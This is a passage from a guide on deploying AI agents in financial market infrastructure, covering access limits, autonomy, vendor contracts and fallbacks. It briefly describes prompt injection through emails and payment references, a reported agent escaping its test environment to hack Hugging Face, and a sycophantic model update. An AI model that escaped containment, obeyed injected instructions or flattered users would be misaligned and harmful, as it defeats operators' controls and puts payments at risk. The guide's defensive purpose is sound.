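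Filters can block many such attempts. The FSB's draft lists AI-powered firewalls among the available tools but recommends several layers of defence, because advanced AI can sometimes defeat a layer such as detection. A filter that stops 99% of attempts would still have a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100 independent tries.

The operator should therefore ask what an agent could do if an attacker controlled it completely. The agent in the table above could read performance logs and change the logging on four servers, which would be a nuisance. With an engineer's full access, it could stop settlement. Limiting access is the main defence because it works even if no one notices the attack.

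Separating reading from acting also helps. A model could read members' emails and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the member's name, a date and an amount. A conventional program would then act on the form without processing the email. A malicious email could still put a false amount in the form, but it could not make the program take a new kind of action.

The agent must not be able to get around its limits. Reuters mentions a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An operator should have specialists attack the limits before the agent goes live, rather than assume they work as designed.

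Limiting a model's access protects less when a permitted action is itself dangerous. An attacker who wants to get a payment through only needs the screening model to recommend closing an alert, which is part of its normal job. In such cases, the operator has to rely on fixed rules and on people reading the alerts.

### How far autonomy should go

Operators have good reasons to give a model more autonomy. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours a week, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. In a retail payment system that runs through the night, an agent could hold a suspicious payment within seconds, while a manager on call might need twenty minutes to log in.

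Waiting for a person can also cause harm. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that delays for human approval could increase liquidity risk and make hedging less effective. If a bank needs an incoming payment of £50 million before it can send its own payments, holding that payment may delay several others.

People also make mistakes that a machine might catch. In September 2024, extra logging slowed settlement at CHAPS. A simple script that compared the settings with an approved list over the weekend might have caught the problem beforehand. An agent might have caught it too, but the script's behaviour would have been entirely predictable. Ordinary automation can provide much of the speed that people hope to gain from agents, so an operator should first ask whether the task involves any interpretation.

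Margin calls mostly do not need a language model, because a clearing house already calculates them with a fixed model. An agent could usefully answer members' questions about the calls, but it should not change an amount or extend a deadline without a person's approval. Even an extra hour for a failing member would prolong the clearing house's exposure to that member.

The clearing house also cannot test in advance how its members' own agents would react to a large call. In a speech in May, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described work with other authorities on simulating how interactions between AI agents could amplify stress (summarised in a newsletter from the trade association GFMA, 2026).

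**Default management** requires much interpretation, and defaults are rare, so there are few past cases on which to test a model. Declaring a member in default is very hard to reverse once the clearing house has begun to sell the member's positions. An agent could assemble the list of positions, draft notices and check bids for errors, but people should declare the default, choose the hedges and accept the bids.

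Prices can move while a committee deliberates, and supporters of autonomy could object to that delay. The clearing house can reduce the harm by agreeing, while markets are calm, which hedges its staff may make at once and up to what size.

**Final settlement** should not involve a language model. More accurate models will strengthen the case for autonomy in many other tasks, but final settlement only carries out an instruction that others have already checked, so a better model would not improve it.

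## Choosing a model vendor and writing the contract

An operator can restrict what a model does inside its own systems, but it usually has much less control over what the vendor does to the model. That control depends on how the operator obtains the model and what the contract says. Many institutions already face this problem. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to a firm.

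### Four ways to obtain a model

| Route | Who can change the model? | Who can see the data? | Who can cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the vendor | The vendor | The vendor, and possibly the cloud provider whose machines it rents | The vendor |
| Through a cloud provider | The vendor or the cloud provider | The cloud provider, and sometimes the vendor | Either company |
| Inside bought software | The software supplier, or the vendor behind it | The supplier, the vendor and whoever runs the model | Any of these companies |
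| Open weights on the operator's own machines | Only the operator | Only the operator | Nobody remotely, although the licence may restrict some uses |

Buying a model directly from its developer gives the operator a contract with the company that decides when the model changes. Buying through a cloud provider may be quicker, because the operator may already have a contract with that provider that covers audits and data centre locations, but it also makes more of the operator's work depend on that provider. EU clearing houses are already under pressure to diversify their cloud vendors, according to *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026).

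Getting a model through bought software takes the least effort but gives the operator the least control. The payment system operator in the running example gets its screening model this way. The software supplier writes the model's instructions, so the supplier can alter the recommendations without changing the model. It can also switch to a cheaper model. Some software lets customers connect their own account with a model vendor, and an operator should ask for this option because it would then have a direct contract with the vendor.

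If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the operator can download a copy that nobody else can update or withdraw. The operator then has to buy or rent suitable machines, employ people who can run them, and fix security faults itself. If it rents the machines from a cloud provider, that provider can still cut off access to them. The rules on suppliers also still apply, because the Bank of England's *Updated outsourcing and third-party risk management* (2026) counts open source software and machine learning libraries among the third-party arrangements whose risks an operator must assess.

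Open models are often less capable than the best vendor models, but the operator only needs one that reads its alerts well. Suppose an open model misses 1.5% of the alerts that deserve investigation and a vendor's model misses 1%. With 200 such alerts a month, the open model makes one more wrong recommendation than the vendor's, while the vendor's unannounced update in June added 38. For a narrow task like this, control over the version may matter more than slightly better accuracy.

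### What operators and suppliers told CPMI-IOSCO

Much of the evidence on how operators fare with large suppliers comes from a discussion paper that CPMI-IOSCO published in September 2026. The committees surveyed authorities, and they also surveyed 12 international operators before holding a roundtable with them in May 2025. In September 2025 they met 11 suppliers of services such as cloud computing and messaging.

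Operators of clearing houses and payment systems face six challenges in dealing with suppliers. They belong to increasingly complex networks of participants, suppliers and other infrastructures, and a few suppliers dominate some markets. Supply chains are opaque, switching suppliers is hard, and operators often lack bargaining power. National rules also differ, which makes it harder to write one contract that satisfies them all.

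About a third of the operators surveyed could see no further than their direct suppliers. Such an operator would know who sells its screening software but not whose model processes the alerts. Most of the others could see as far as their suppliers' suppliers, so they would know the model vendor but not whose computers that vendor uses. Only a few could see further.

An operator can identify a supplier without having any influence over it. Operators at the roundtable said they found it hard to monitor companies further down the chain, partly because the data were poor. The suppliers acknowledged that their own knowledge of the chain also drops off quickly further down.

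Some operators said they had little or no power to negotiate and often received ready-made contracts. Even when a contract gave them a right to audit, they found that right hard to enforce. CPMI-IOSCO note that an operator can be vital to the financial system and still bring its supplier little revenue.

A language model vendor may earn so little from an operator that it is unlikely to rewrite its contract for them. Suppose the screening model processes 3,000 words per alert and the vendor charges £3 per million words. The operator's 5,000 daily alerts would cost £45 a day, or £11,250 over 250 working days.

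The suppliers gave a more encouraging account. Several said they were willing to tailor contracts for operators and increasingly willing to allow audits, and some had a standard "financial services addendum". CPMI-IOSCO could not establish how many suppliers offer one or how widely it applies to operators. The two sides may have had different contracts in mind.

These findings come from a small group, in which a third of the operators means four if all 12 answered the survey. The suppliers may not have included any company whose main business is language models. Such companies could be less used to working with regulated customers than cloud providers are, or more eager to win those customers.

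CPMI-IOSCO accepted comments until 1 December 2026 and plan to publish them, but none seem to have appeared in the first few days after the deadline. However, the clearing houses' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, drew attention to dependence on third parties in its response to the FSB's draft practices on AI.

### What the rules require of a contract

Under the explanatory notes to Principle 17 of the PFMI, work that an operator outsources should meet the same requirements as work it does itself. The contract should give both the operator and the authorities that oversee it a right to information, and should require a critical supplier to get the operator's approval before outsourcing material parts of the service. The notes also call for robust arrangements for selecting and replacing suppliers.

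The UK's expectations are much more detailed. The Bank of England has separate statements for payment systems and clearing houses, with nearly identical lists of contract terms for material outsourcing. Among other things, a contract should cover:

- service levels, with both qualitative and quantitative measures
- where the supplier will process and store data, and notice before this changes
- audit and inspection rights for the operator and the Bank
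- subcontracting, contingency plans and termination
- notice of anything that could seriously affect the supplier's ability to meet the agreed service levels.

The Bank of England expects payment system operators to obtain its non-objection to new material third-party arrangements and to significant changes in existing ones. An operator should therefore ask in advance whether a new version of its screening model counts as a significant change. From 18 March 2027, revised versions of both statements will also cover new duties to notify the Bank before entering into a material arrangement and to send it a yearly register of them.

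In the EU, Articles 28 to 30 of DORA cover suppliers of technology services. Article 28 requires a firm to have a strategy for the risks from these suppliers, and Article 29 requires it to consider before signing whether the contract would leave it dependent on a supplier that is hard to replace. Article 30, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*, requires the full contract to be in one written document that includes the service levels. Standard terms that link to web pages the vendor can edit at any time fit poorly with this requirement, so an operator should have those pages attached to the contract as they stood on the day of signing.

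For services that support critical functions, Article 30 adds rights to audit the supplier and a transition period when the contract ends. Separate European Commission standards specify what a firm must assess before it lets a supplier subcontract such services.

Since December 2024, SEC rules have required the board of a securities clearing house to oversee the risks from suppliers of core services. Management has to evaluate those risks and submit the agreements to the board for approval. A board that sees only a price and a description of the software could easily approve a contract without learning that the software includes a language model.

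The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, issued comparable principles on third-party risk in December 2025. iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026) counts nine for banks and three for supervisors. Under the principles, contracts for critical services should give a bank advance notice when its supplier starts using or replaces a key nth party (a subcontractor further down the supply chain), and the right to audit that subcontractor. These terms go further than the PFMI notes and suit cases where a model is hidden inside purchased software.

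In September 2026 four American agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance for banks on third-party risk with a less prescriptive version, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would still be liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities.

The Bank of England's list does not specifically mention changes to the product itself. Under a contract based on this list, a vendor would have to notify the operator if it moved the data to another country, but might not have to if it replaced the model, unless the change threatened the agreed service levels. The operator has to negotiate a requirement to give notice of model changes itself.

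### Version changes and testing

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let business customers select a dated version of a model instead of always getting the latest one. This prevents many silent updates, but only until the vendor retires that version. Anthropic promised in its published policy to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before withdrawing GPT-4.5 Preview. Vendors often revise these terms, so an operator should check the current text.

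Sixty days' notice is probably too short for a high-ranked use. The payment system operator might need one week to add recent alerts to its test set, one to compare the old and new versions, three to rewrite the instructions and test again, four for a parallel run and two for the risk function's decision. Together these steps would take 77 days. If the software supplier takes three weeks to pass on the vendor's notice, the operator would have only 39 days left. It should ask for six months' notice, counted from the day the operator itself receives it.

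The right to stay on a version should cover the whole service. A vendor could change the filters that block certain requests, the default settings, or the software that runs the model, or replace the model with a compressed copy that costs less to run. Any of these could change the answers while the version name stays the same. The contract should therefore count anything that could affect the output as a change.

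Vendors will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes. The operator can accept this if the vendor reports the fix at once and, where safe, keeps the old version available for comparison. Without the old version, the operator could compare the new one only with past results.

The operator also needs permission to test the model. Standard terms may prohibit deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, such as hiding false instructions in a payment reference to see whether the model follows them. The contract should allow such tests, give the operator access to new versions before they replace old ones, and provide enough capacity for testing. If the vendor limits the account to 5,000 requests a day, a test on 30,000 alerts would take six days even if the operator stopped its normal screening.

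### Data, audits and subcontractors

Screening alerts contain names, account details and suspicions about particular people. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said they did not train their models on business customers' data by default. The contract should prohibit such training outright. It should also state how long the vendor keeps the alerts and the model's answers, and which of its employees can read them when investigating misuse. The operator should plan for exceptions, because a court can order a vendor to keep data it had promised to delete, as a US court did with OpenAI in 2025.

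Encryption protects data on the way to the vendor and in storage, but the vendor's machines normally have to decrypt an alert before the model can process it. So the Bank of England also expects operators to assess the risks to data in memory. The Bank does not require operators to keep data in the UK and warns against reading its statement as favouring such restrictions. But the operator should know every country where the vendor processes the data, and where any staff with access to it are based.

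An auditor can learn little from a model's weights and more from checking the vendor's change records, who can alter the live service, whether the vendor deletes old data, and whether customers get the version they selected. The Bank of England expects contracts for material outsourcing to include unrestricted audit rights, and expects operators to use them when appropriate. Certificates from the vendor can help, but the operator has to assess whether they cover the systems it depends on. If an on-site audit would endanger other customers, the operator and vendor may agree on an alternative, but the operator should keep the right to audit on site.

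An operator that buys software with a model built in can enforce its contract only against the software supplier. That contract should require the supplier to obtain the same terms from the model vendor, including notice of version changes and audit rights. The Bank of England says payment system operators should agree to subcontracting only if the subcontractor gives them and the Bank equivalent rights. It also suggests that an operator that already has a contract with the subcontractor use that relationship to assess the services it receives indirectly.

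### Incidents, liability and termination

If the contract covers only uptime, the vendor has no duty to report that the model has become worse, so the operator could add a measure of quality. A vendor is unlikely to guarantee how many sanctions matches its model will catch, since it does not control the alerts or the instructions. But it might agree to investigate within a day if the answers to 100 standard cases change by more than an agreed amount. It should also report faults that it finds or hears about from other customers.

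Compensation from the vendor will rarely cover the operator's loss. In 2025, the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic generally limited their liability to about what the customer had paid over the previous year. For the payment system operator, that would be £11,250. If a mistake sent £600,000 to a fraudster, the operator could recover less than 2% of the loss under that limit, even if it could show that the vendor was at fault. The operator can ask for a higher limit for data breaches and unannounced changes, but it should assume that it will bear most losses itself.

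The operator also needs to know when the vendor may end or suspend the service. Vendors commonly reserve the right to suspend accounts suspected of misuse. Sanctions alerts mention weapons, drugs and terrorism, so an automated check could flag legitimate screening as misuse and cut it off in the middle of the day. The contract should require a warning and a call to a named person before any suspension, except in an emergency. It should also require the vendor to try filtering individual requests before suspending the whole account.

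The operator should be able to leave without penalty if the vendor breaks the terms on versions or data. The Bank of England accepts termination rights limited to cases such as serious breaches and risks beyond the operator's tolerance. The contract should also require the vendor to keep the service running while the operator carries out its exit plan.

### When the vendor refuses

Operators will not get every clause they want. In June 2025, one financial firm complained to the EU's financial regulators that a critical technology supplier had refused to add DORA terms to its contract unless the firm paid for a "regulatory package". EIOPA's *3370* (2025) lists the firm's question as "Rejected", so it did not settle who should pay. DORA allows suppliers to charge for help with incidents if the price is set in advance.

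The Bank of England asks payment system operators to notify it if a material outsourcing supplier will not agree to terms the operators need in order to comply. It may then issue a direction to the operator about its relationship with the supplier. The legal pressure therefore falls on the operator rather than the vendor, though the vendor may still negotiate to avoid losing a whole group of regulated customers. The statement for clearing houses also requires them to notify the Bank, which will consider whether the clearing house can still meet its legal obligations on outsourcing.

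Some missing clauses matter less because the operator can protect itself in other ways:

| What the vendor refuses | What the operator can do instead | Can a high-ranked use go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | Run standard cases every morning before opening | Only if staff or another model can take over that day |
| Six months' notice of retirement | Keep a second model tested and ready | Yes, while the second model is still available |
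| An individual on-site audit | Join a pooled audit, keeping the underlying right | Yes, if the audit covers the relevant systems |
| A ban on training with the operator's data | Remove confidential details first | No for screening, because the model needs the names |
| A higher liability limit | Hold more capital or buy insurance | Yes, if the operator can afford the loss |

Buying jointly can help operators by letting them draw on their members' bargaining power. If 20 operators each spent £11,250 a year, their combined £225,000 would still be a small account for a leading vendor. Their members, which include large banks, are much more valuable customers. These banks need similar rights over data, audits and subcontractors, so operators could ask vendors to extend terms the banks have already negotiated. Looser American guidance might weaken this approach if it led US banks to ask for less.

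Suppliers told CPMI-IOSCO that they prefer standard contracts and that when they change one contract, they try to apply the change widely, so one well-drafted clause could benefit many operators. An operator that belongs to a larger group can also use the group's purchasing power. Competing operators should take legal advice before discussing contracts with one another and limit their discussions to contract terms, since agreeing on prices or on which vendor to boycott could break competition law.

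In a pooled audit, several operators send one team to examine a supplier they share. If ten operators split a hypothetical £200,000 audit, each pays £20,000, which is still more than the screening model's annual fee. The vendor also handles one visit instead of ten. The Bank of England allows such audits for material outsourcing but expects each operator to work out what the findings mean for its own use. A weakness in version control might be trivial for an operator that uses the model to draft holiday notices but serious for one that uses it to screen payments. Each operator also still has to test how well the model reads its own alerts, because the audit cannot show this.

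Another option is to accept the vendor's terms but use the model for something less dangerous. If the vendor will not agree to keep the model version unchanged, the payment system operator could let the model draft reports for investigators while analysts continue to read every alert in full. The operator would have to watch whether staff gradually come to depend on the model more, because a low-ranked tool can become critical this way while still covered by the weak contract signed for drafting reports.

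The operator should decline a contract if the vendor refuses to protect confidential data or to say which companies will process it, because the operator could not then meet its own obligations. Declining would mean losing the time the model might have saved, and analysts would continue to make mistakes it might have caught. Testing an open model before negotiations begin would give the operator a realistic alternative, and might make the vendor more flexible.

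## Keeping the service running when a model fails or is withdrawn

When a screening model stops, the operator needs another way to screen the waiting payments, even if a good contract gives it notice and some legal rights. The best choice depends on how the model has failed.

### Five kinds of failure

On 23 November 2026, requests to Anthropic's Claude models began to fail at 09:50 UTC, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic deployed a fix within 20 minutes, but the tracking site did not show normal service until 11:08. The errors affected the company's newest models and its smaller ones at the same time. Kanchwala's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* describes a similar outage on 24 August. IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI API problems on 19 November 2026* (2026) records a 56-minute fault that affected only one OpenAI model,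 GPT-6 Luna. A customer could have avoided that fault by switching to another OpenAI model, but switching to another Anthropic model would probably not have helped on 23 November.

**Slow or rationed service.** Suppose 714 alerts arrive each hour and the vendor, short of capacity, processes only 400 an hour for each customer. A simple check shows the model as available because it still answers, but after seven hours about 2,200 alerts are waiting. The closest recent case is a billing fault. *Anthropic API problems on 2 December 2026* (IsAIDownNow, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that day that delays in applying purchased credits might leave some customers blocked. An operator that pays in advance should therefore keep a large balance.

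A fallback that starts only when requests fail will not start if a model keeps answering but its answers get worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began to reverse the update three days later. A model can also get worse without a new version. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software that runs Claude intermittently degraded its answers, and Anthropic later said that its own tests had not detected the decline.

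**Withdrawal.** In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority owners in China or other places it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. Governments can act even faster. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so a firm could run its own copy without the company's service.

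**Security breach.** In November 2025 an attacker stole names, email addresses and other account details of some OpenAI business customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer website. OpenAI said the attacker did not get customers' prompts, passwords or access keys. A worse breach could expose screening alerts or let an attacker alter the model's recommendations. The operator would then have to disconnect from the model service while it was still working, and review again the alerts the model had closed since the attacker got in.

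### What can take the model's place

| Fallback | Helps with | Does not help if |
|---|---|---|
| A second vendor's model | Most failures at the first vendor | Both vendors depend on the same failed cloud provider |
| An older fixed version from the same vendor | A worse update | The vendor has an outage, suffers a breach or cuts off the operator |
| An open-weight model in reserve | Any failure at the vendor | The operator's own machines are down or compromised |
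| Simple rules | Clear-cut alerts, and putting the queue in order | Most alerts need interpretation |
| Manual work | Any failure of the model | There are too few trained people |

Operators have to test each fallback model on their own alerts, because a model that does well with one set of instructions may do badly with another. If an operator has spent months adjusting its instructions to the first vendor's model, the fallback might answer "no match" where the screening software expects "close", or refuse to discuss a payment that mentions weapons.

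Two models with the same error rate can also make different mistakes. If each misses 3 of 300 alerts that deserve investigation, one may miss alerts involving Russian names and the other alerts involving companies that have changed their names. When the operator switches from the first model to the second, analysts who have learned to double-check Russian names will be checking for the wrong mistakes. The operator should give them a one-page list of the second model's known weaknesses.

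Even an accurate backup can overwhelm the staff. If it sends 20% of alerts to analysts instead of 10%, they have 1,000 to read each day instead of 500, and the operator needs ten analysts instead of five.

The cheapest way to keep a second model ready is to use it every day. The operator could send it 5% of live alerts, or 250 a day, without acting on its answers. Staff would then discover problems such as an expired password or a changed output format before an emergency. At the invented price used earlier, £3 per million words, this would cost £2.25 a day. Sending every alert to both models would add £45 a day, and a jump in disagreements could show that one has got worse. The time people spend reading the disagreements and the risk of sharing confidential data with another company are bigger concerns than the price.

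An operator that runs an open-weight model avoids that sharing but needs enough machines for the busiest hour. If one machine processes 300 alerts an hour and 1,000 arrive at the peak, the operator needs four. It should also keep its own copy of the weights, since the download site may be unavailable when they are needed.

Simple rules can close some alerts without a model. For example, a rule might close an alert if an investigator has already cleared the same customer against the same sanctions entry and neither record has changed. The operator should test each rule on past alerts that deserved investigation and reject it if it closes any of them.

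### How many people the manual fallback needs

Without the model, reading 5,000 alerts a day takes about 48 people, at four minutes per alert and seven working hours per person. If the operator eventually lets the model close 90% of alerts by itself, the remaining 500 need only about five people, plus a few to check samples of the model's closures.

If the model then fails for a day, the five analysts can read 105 alerts each, or 525 in total, leaving 4,475 unread and the related payments on hold. After five days without the model, the backlog would be 22,375 alerts.

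When the model is restored after one day, it closes 90% of the waiting alerts and leaves about 450 for the five analysts. Together they can read only 25 more alerts a day than normally reach them, so clearing the backlog would take 18 working days, or about six hours of overtime from each analyst. The operator also needs the vendor's permission to send nearly twice the usual number of requests on the day the model is restored.

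Short outages are much easier to handle. If alerts arrive evenly over seven hours, an outage as long as the one on 23 November would leave about 830 of them waiting. Once the model was running again, it would close most of these, and the analysts could read the rest with about an hour of overtime each. An operator that has only experienced outages like this may wrongly conclude that five people are enough.

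The operator should base the number of trained people on its impact tolerance. If it allows at most 1,000 unread alerts at the end of a day without the model, people must read the other 4,000. That takes 39 people at 105 alerts each, so the operator needs 34 in reserve. If it allows no unread alerts, it needs all 48 people.

These figures assume that people still read alerts at the old speed. If lack of practice has slowed them to six minutes an alert, each reads 70 a day and the operator needs 58 people to stay within the same tolerance. The reserve staff should therefore join the quarterly sessions held without the model, and they need current passwords and training. They might normally work in other departments, but a cyber-attack that disables the model could make those departments busy too.

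An operator can reduce the number of reviewers it needs by combining fallbacks. If tested rules safely close 40% of alerts, 3,000 remain, and 29 people can read them all in a day. The rules could also put urgent payments first, such as a margin payment to a clearing house or money for a house purchase due that afternoon. The five regular analysts could then provide a minimum service for about 500 payments while the other payments waited.

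Staff will be tempted to release the rest of the queue unread as closing time approaches. The operator should prohibit this in advance, because the 4,475 unread alerts would include about nine that deserve investigation. The operator should also agree with its supervisor how long it may hold payments then. If it cannot stay within its impact tolerance with its current staff and backups, it should reduce the model's role or pay for a better fallback.

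### Leaving a vendor for good

A fallback keeps the service running for hours or days, while an exit plan moves the work permanently to another model or back to people. In the earlier timetable, adopting a new version took 77 days. If the operator had to start from nothing after a government order, it would need 43 extra analysts for 55 working days, or 2,365 analyst-days. Manual work alone is therefore a poor exit plan for a use of this size.

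Instead, the operator should choose a replacement in advance and do most of the testing while the first model still works. The exit plan should name the person who can start the move and the people who will carry it out. It should also list what the operator needs to keep:

- the test alerts and their correct answers
- the instructions, settings and connecting software
- the model's past recommendations, with the evidence it used.

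The operator should keep the old model's past recommendations because it may have to explain a payment years later, when it can no longer run that model. It also needs proof that the vendor has deleted its copies of the operator's confidential data, and it should revoke every access key once it has finished moving to the new model.

An orderly exit from a vendor can take months, but the operator should also rehearse leaving without the vendor's cooperation, using only files the operator already holds. If staff cannot find the current instructions because the software supplier keeps them, the exit plan depends on a company that may be unavailable.

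### How a hardware fault stopped T2 for hours

An outage in Europe shows how much time an operator can lose before switching to a working backup. T2, the payment system of the Eurosystem (the European Central Bank and the euro area's national central banks), settled an average of 431,067 euro payments a day in 2025, worth €1.9 trillion, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. A related system, T2S, settles securities.

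On 27 February 2025 T2S began to fail at 8.07am Frankfurt time and T2 at 10.15am, according to ESMA's *The treatment of settlement fails with respect to the CSDR penalty mechanism*. Staff first suspected an error in the shared database. If that had been right, moving to the backup site would have copied the error there, so they searched through transactions for it while the systems were offline. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reconstructs what happened next:

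| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11.30am | Managers open an emergency channel for critical payments |
| Afternoon | Staff identify a defective hardware component |
| Shortly before 4pm | The move to the backup begins |
| 5.15pm | The move is complete |
| 6pm | Settlement resumes, continuing until midnight |

The ECB reported that a component and the mechanism meant to take over from it had failed together, which the vendor called unprecedented. *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays* (Körner, 2026) confirms that T2 was down for about eight hours and T2S for about ten.

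Staff began moving T2S to its backup almost eight hours into the ten-hour outage, and the move and restart took a little over two hours. Even if they had started at 8.07am, they would have narrowly missed the two-hour target for resuming service, so an operator with a backup this slow has no time to diagnose the fault first.

Participants had to enter each payment manually in the emergency channel, and only a few dozen went through. Reuters reports that more than 15,000 people in Greece received welfare payments late, and many salaries and pensions in Austria were also delayed. T2 stayed open until midnight, but some payments still arrived too late for banks to process in time the next day. The Eurosystem acknowledged in its own review that banks may be unable to keep their systems open when T2 closes late. Its user guide now gives 10pm as the latest appropriate closing time, according to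 the June edition of Körner's *Operational matters* (2026).

After five major incidents in 2020, a review by the consultancy Deloitte found weaknesses in the Eurosystem's recovery tests, according to Finextra's *ECB told to fix crisis management comms and disaster recovery*. After the 2025 outage, the Eurosystem drew up 20 further actions. In March 2026 it scheduled a six-hour live trial of its contingency system, mandatory for critical participants. Those participants must now also test their contingency arrangements or a second connection in live operations every six months.

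### Would an AI-assisted team have done better?

A language model could have helped mainly during those eight hours, since it could not have made the move itself much faster. It could have searched transactions for the suspected database error, compared the storage system's logs with those from a normal day, and suggested tests to tell a database fault from a hardware fault. It could also have drafted updates for banks while engineers worked.

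But a model might also have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing. If engineers had told it they suspected the database, it could have produced a detailed list of reasons to agree. As a precaution, engineers can give the same logs to a second session without mentioning their theory. They should also ask what evidence would prove the theory wrong. Neither method is certain to work on a fault that the hardware vendor has never seen.

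An agent with permission to start the move could have saved hours in this case. But if the database had really been corrupt, the agent could have spread the damage to the backup. The decision should stay with people, who can prepare for it sooner. For example, the operator could require one team to begin the safety checks within ten minutes of an outage while another looks for the cause.

A model would probably help more with familiar faults. On 24 November 2025 a software release changed how T2 logged certain queries. The change used so much processing capacity that T2 slowed down from 4pm, and staff did not stop the faulty process until 8.05pm, according to the February edition of Körner's *Operational matters* (2026). Extra logging had slowed CHAPS similarly a year earlier. A model with access to recent changes and processor use might have pointed to the new logging within minutes, although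 a conventional alarm on processor use could have done so too.

The operations team must also be able to work without its language model. If the model runs at the failed site, it may go down with the systems it is supposed to diagnose. If it runs at an outside vendor, the operator may have to send sensitive logs there during a crisis. The ECB keeps even the locations of T2's servers secret. A small open-weight model on separate machines would avoid both problems, but engineers should still hold some drills without any model.

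### What supervisors expect in severe scenarios

The Bank of England expects operators to prepare for disruptions longer than a 78-minute model outage. They should be able to restore critical data from backups that nobody can alter, rebuild critical applications and core infrastructure, and switch to a third site or a stand-in service. They should also test their recovery plans rigorously with members and suppliers. An operator that cannot stay within its impact tolerance in a severe cyber-attack or supplier outage needs a funded plan to fix this.

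Language models make the requirement to rebuild harder to meet. An operator can restore its own instructions, settings and test alerts from a backup, as well as an open-weight model if it has kept a clean copy and has machines to run it. It can't restore a vendor's model this way. The Bank also suggests requiring suppliers to build their own recovery capabilities, which an operator could ask of a model vendor. If the operator falls back on manual work, the five analysts in the screening example could sustain only a minimum service, and only if the operator had already decided which payments to prioritise.

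In 2026 the Bank and the industry have been running two exercises, the Cyber & Operational Resilience Stress Test and SIMEX, to find weaknesses across the sector in a long disruption at a major cloud provider. The same scenario is a useful test of an operator's AI plans, because its main model, its second vendor and the system that stores its test results may all depend on the same cloud. Many other institutions could also lose their models at the same time, and the second vendor might then have to ration its service.

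The cyber threat is also growing. In May 2026 the UK authorities warned that frontier models, the most capable available, can already do more in cyber security than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. The FCA's *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*, issued with the Bank of England and the Treasury, tells firms to find and fix more weaknesses faster, using automation where appropriate. It covers open-source software and suppliers, and asks boards to understand the risks well enough to set strategy and decide on investment. The statement reinforces existing expectations without adding new ones. The Bank of England also tells operators to assume that an attack will succeed, so they need to invest in recovery as well as prevention.

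CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026) offers more practical help. The draft, published in September 2026 with comments due by 1 December, sets out voluntary tools to supplement CPMI-IOSCO's 2016 cyber guidance. An operator could use the tools to organise its preparations, but it would still have to test whether its own fallbacks work.

Faster repairs can cause outages. T2 failed on 29 June and again on 6 July 2026, the second time for less than an hour, because of a recent software update, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*. Rushing out a security fix could cause a similar failure, but waiting for the usual tests could leave attackers a way in for weeks. An operator should therefore prepare a shorter set of tests for urgent fixes, apply each fix to one part of the system first where possible, and rehearse reversing it. Staff also need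 a way to isolate the affected system while the rest of the service continues, in case reversing the fix would reopen a weakness that attackers are already using.

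## Measuring how far the system depends on the same vendors

An operator can list its own vendors and prepare for each one to fail, but it cannot find out on its own which vendors other operators and their members use. It therefore does not know whether one vendor's failure would make everyone need their fallbacks on the same day.

### One operator's dependence and the system's

Suppose a securities depository uses one vendor's model to screen alerts, search system logs and answer members' questions. If that vendor fails and no other institution uses it, the depository has a serious problem, but other operators' models keep working. Now suppose ten other operators all use a second vendor's model, each for a single task. Each has tested a fallback and could fairly call its own dependence modest. Yet if that vendor failed, all ten would turn to their fallbacks within the hour.

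CPMI-IOSCO asked operators to rate the risk of having few suppliers to choose from and the risk of buying several services from one supplier. About three quarters rated each risk as high or medium. Operators active in two or more regions tended to worry more about the lack of choice, while those in a single country tended to worry more about relying on one supplier. The survey was small and covered suppliers of every kind, so it does not measure how concentrated operators' use of AI is.

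Just under half of the operators said they explicitly considered how they might pass risk on to the institutions around them. At the roundtable, operators argued that someone should assess concentration across the whole ecosystem as well as at each operator. Supervisors are better placed than operators to do this, but CPMI-IOSCO warn that an operator's supervisor may only be able to collect data from operators in its own country. That data could leave out many of a model vendor's customers, which may include banks, insurers and operators in dozens of countries.

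### The layers beneath an application

When an analyst clicks on an alert in the screening software, the software sends the text to a model, which runs on a cloud provider's machines, which contain specialised chips. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) assesses how concentrated each of these layers is:

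| Layer | Concentration in 2025, according to the FSB | What happens if a supplier fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most concentrated layer | Existing chips keep working, so a shortage builds up over months |
| Cloud | A few global companies dominate | Every model on the affected machines stops |
| Model | Tends towards concentration, though open-weight models may reduce it | Every application that uses the model stops or gives worse answers |
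| Application | Varies with the type of application | Only that supplier's customers lose the service |

The FSB counts training data as a fifth layer. Data cannot suffer an outage, but if two companies train their models on much of the same text, the models may have the same gaps.

Applications that look different may depend on the same model. An operator might compare five screening products with different brands, prices and features, all of which send their alerts to the same model. Buying two of them so that one can cover for the other would protect the operator against a fault in either product, but not against a fault in the model.

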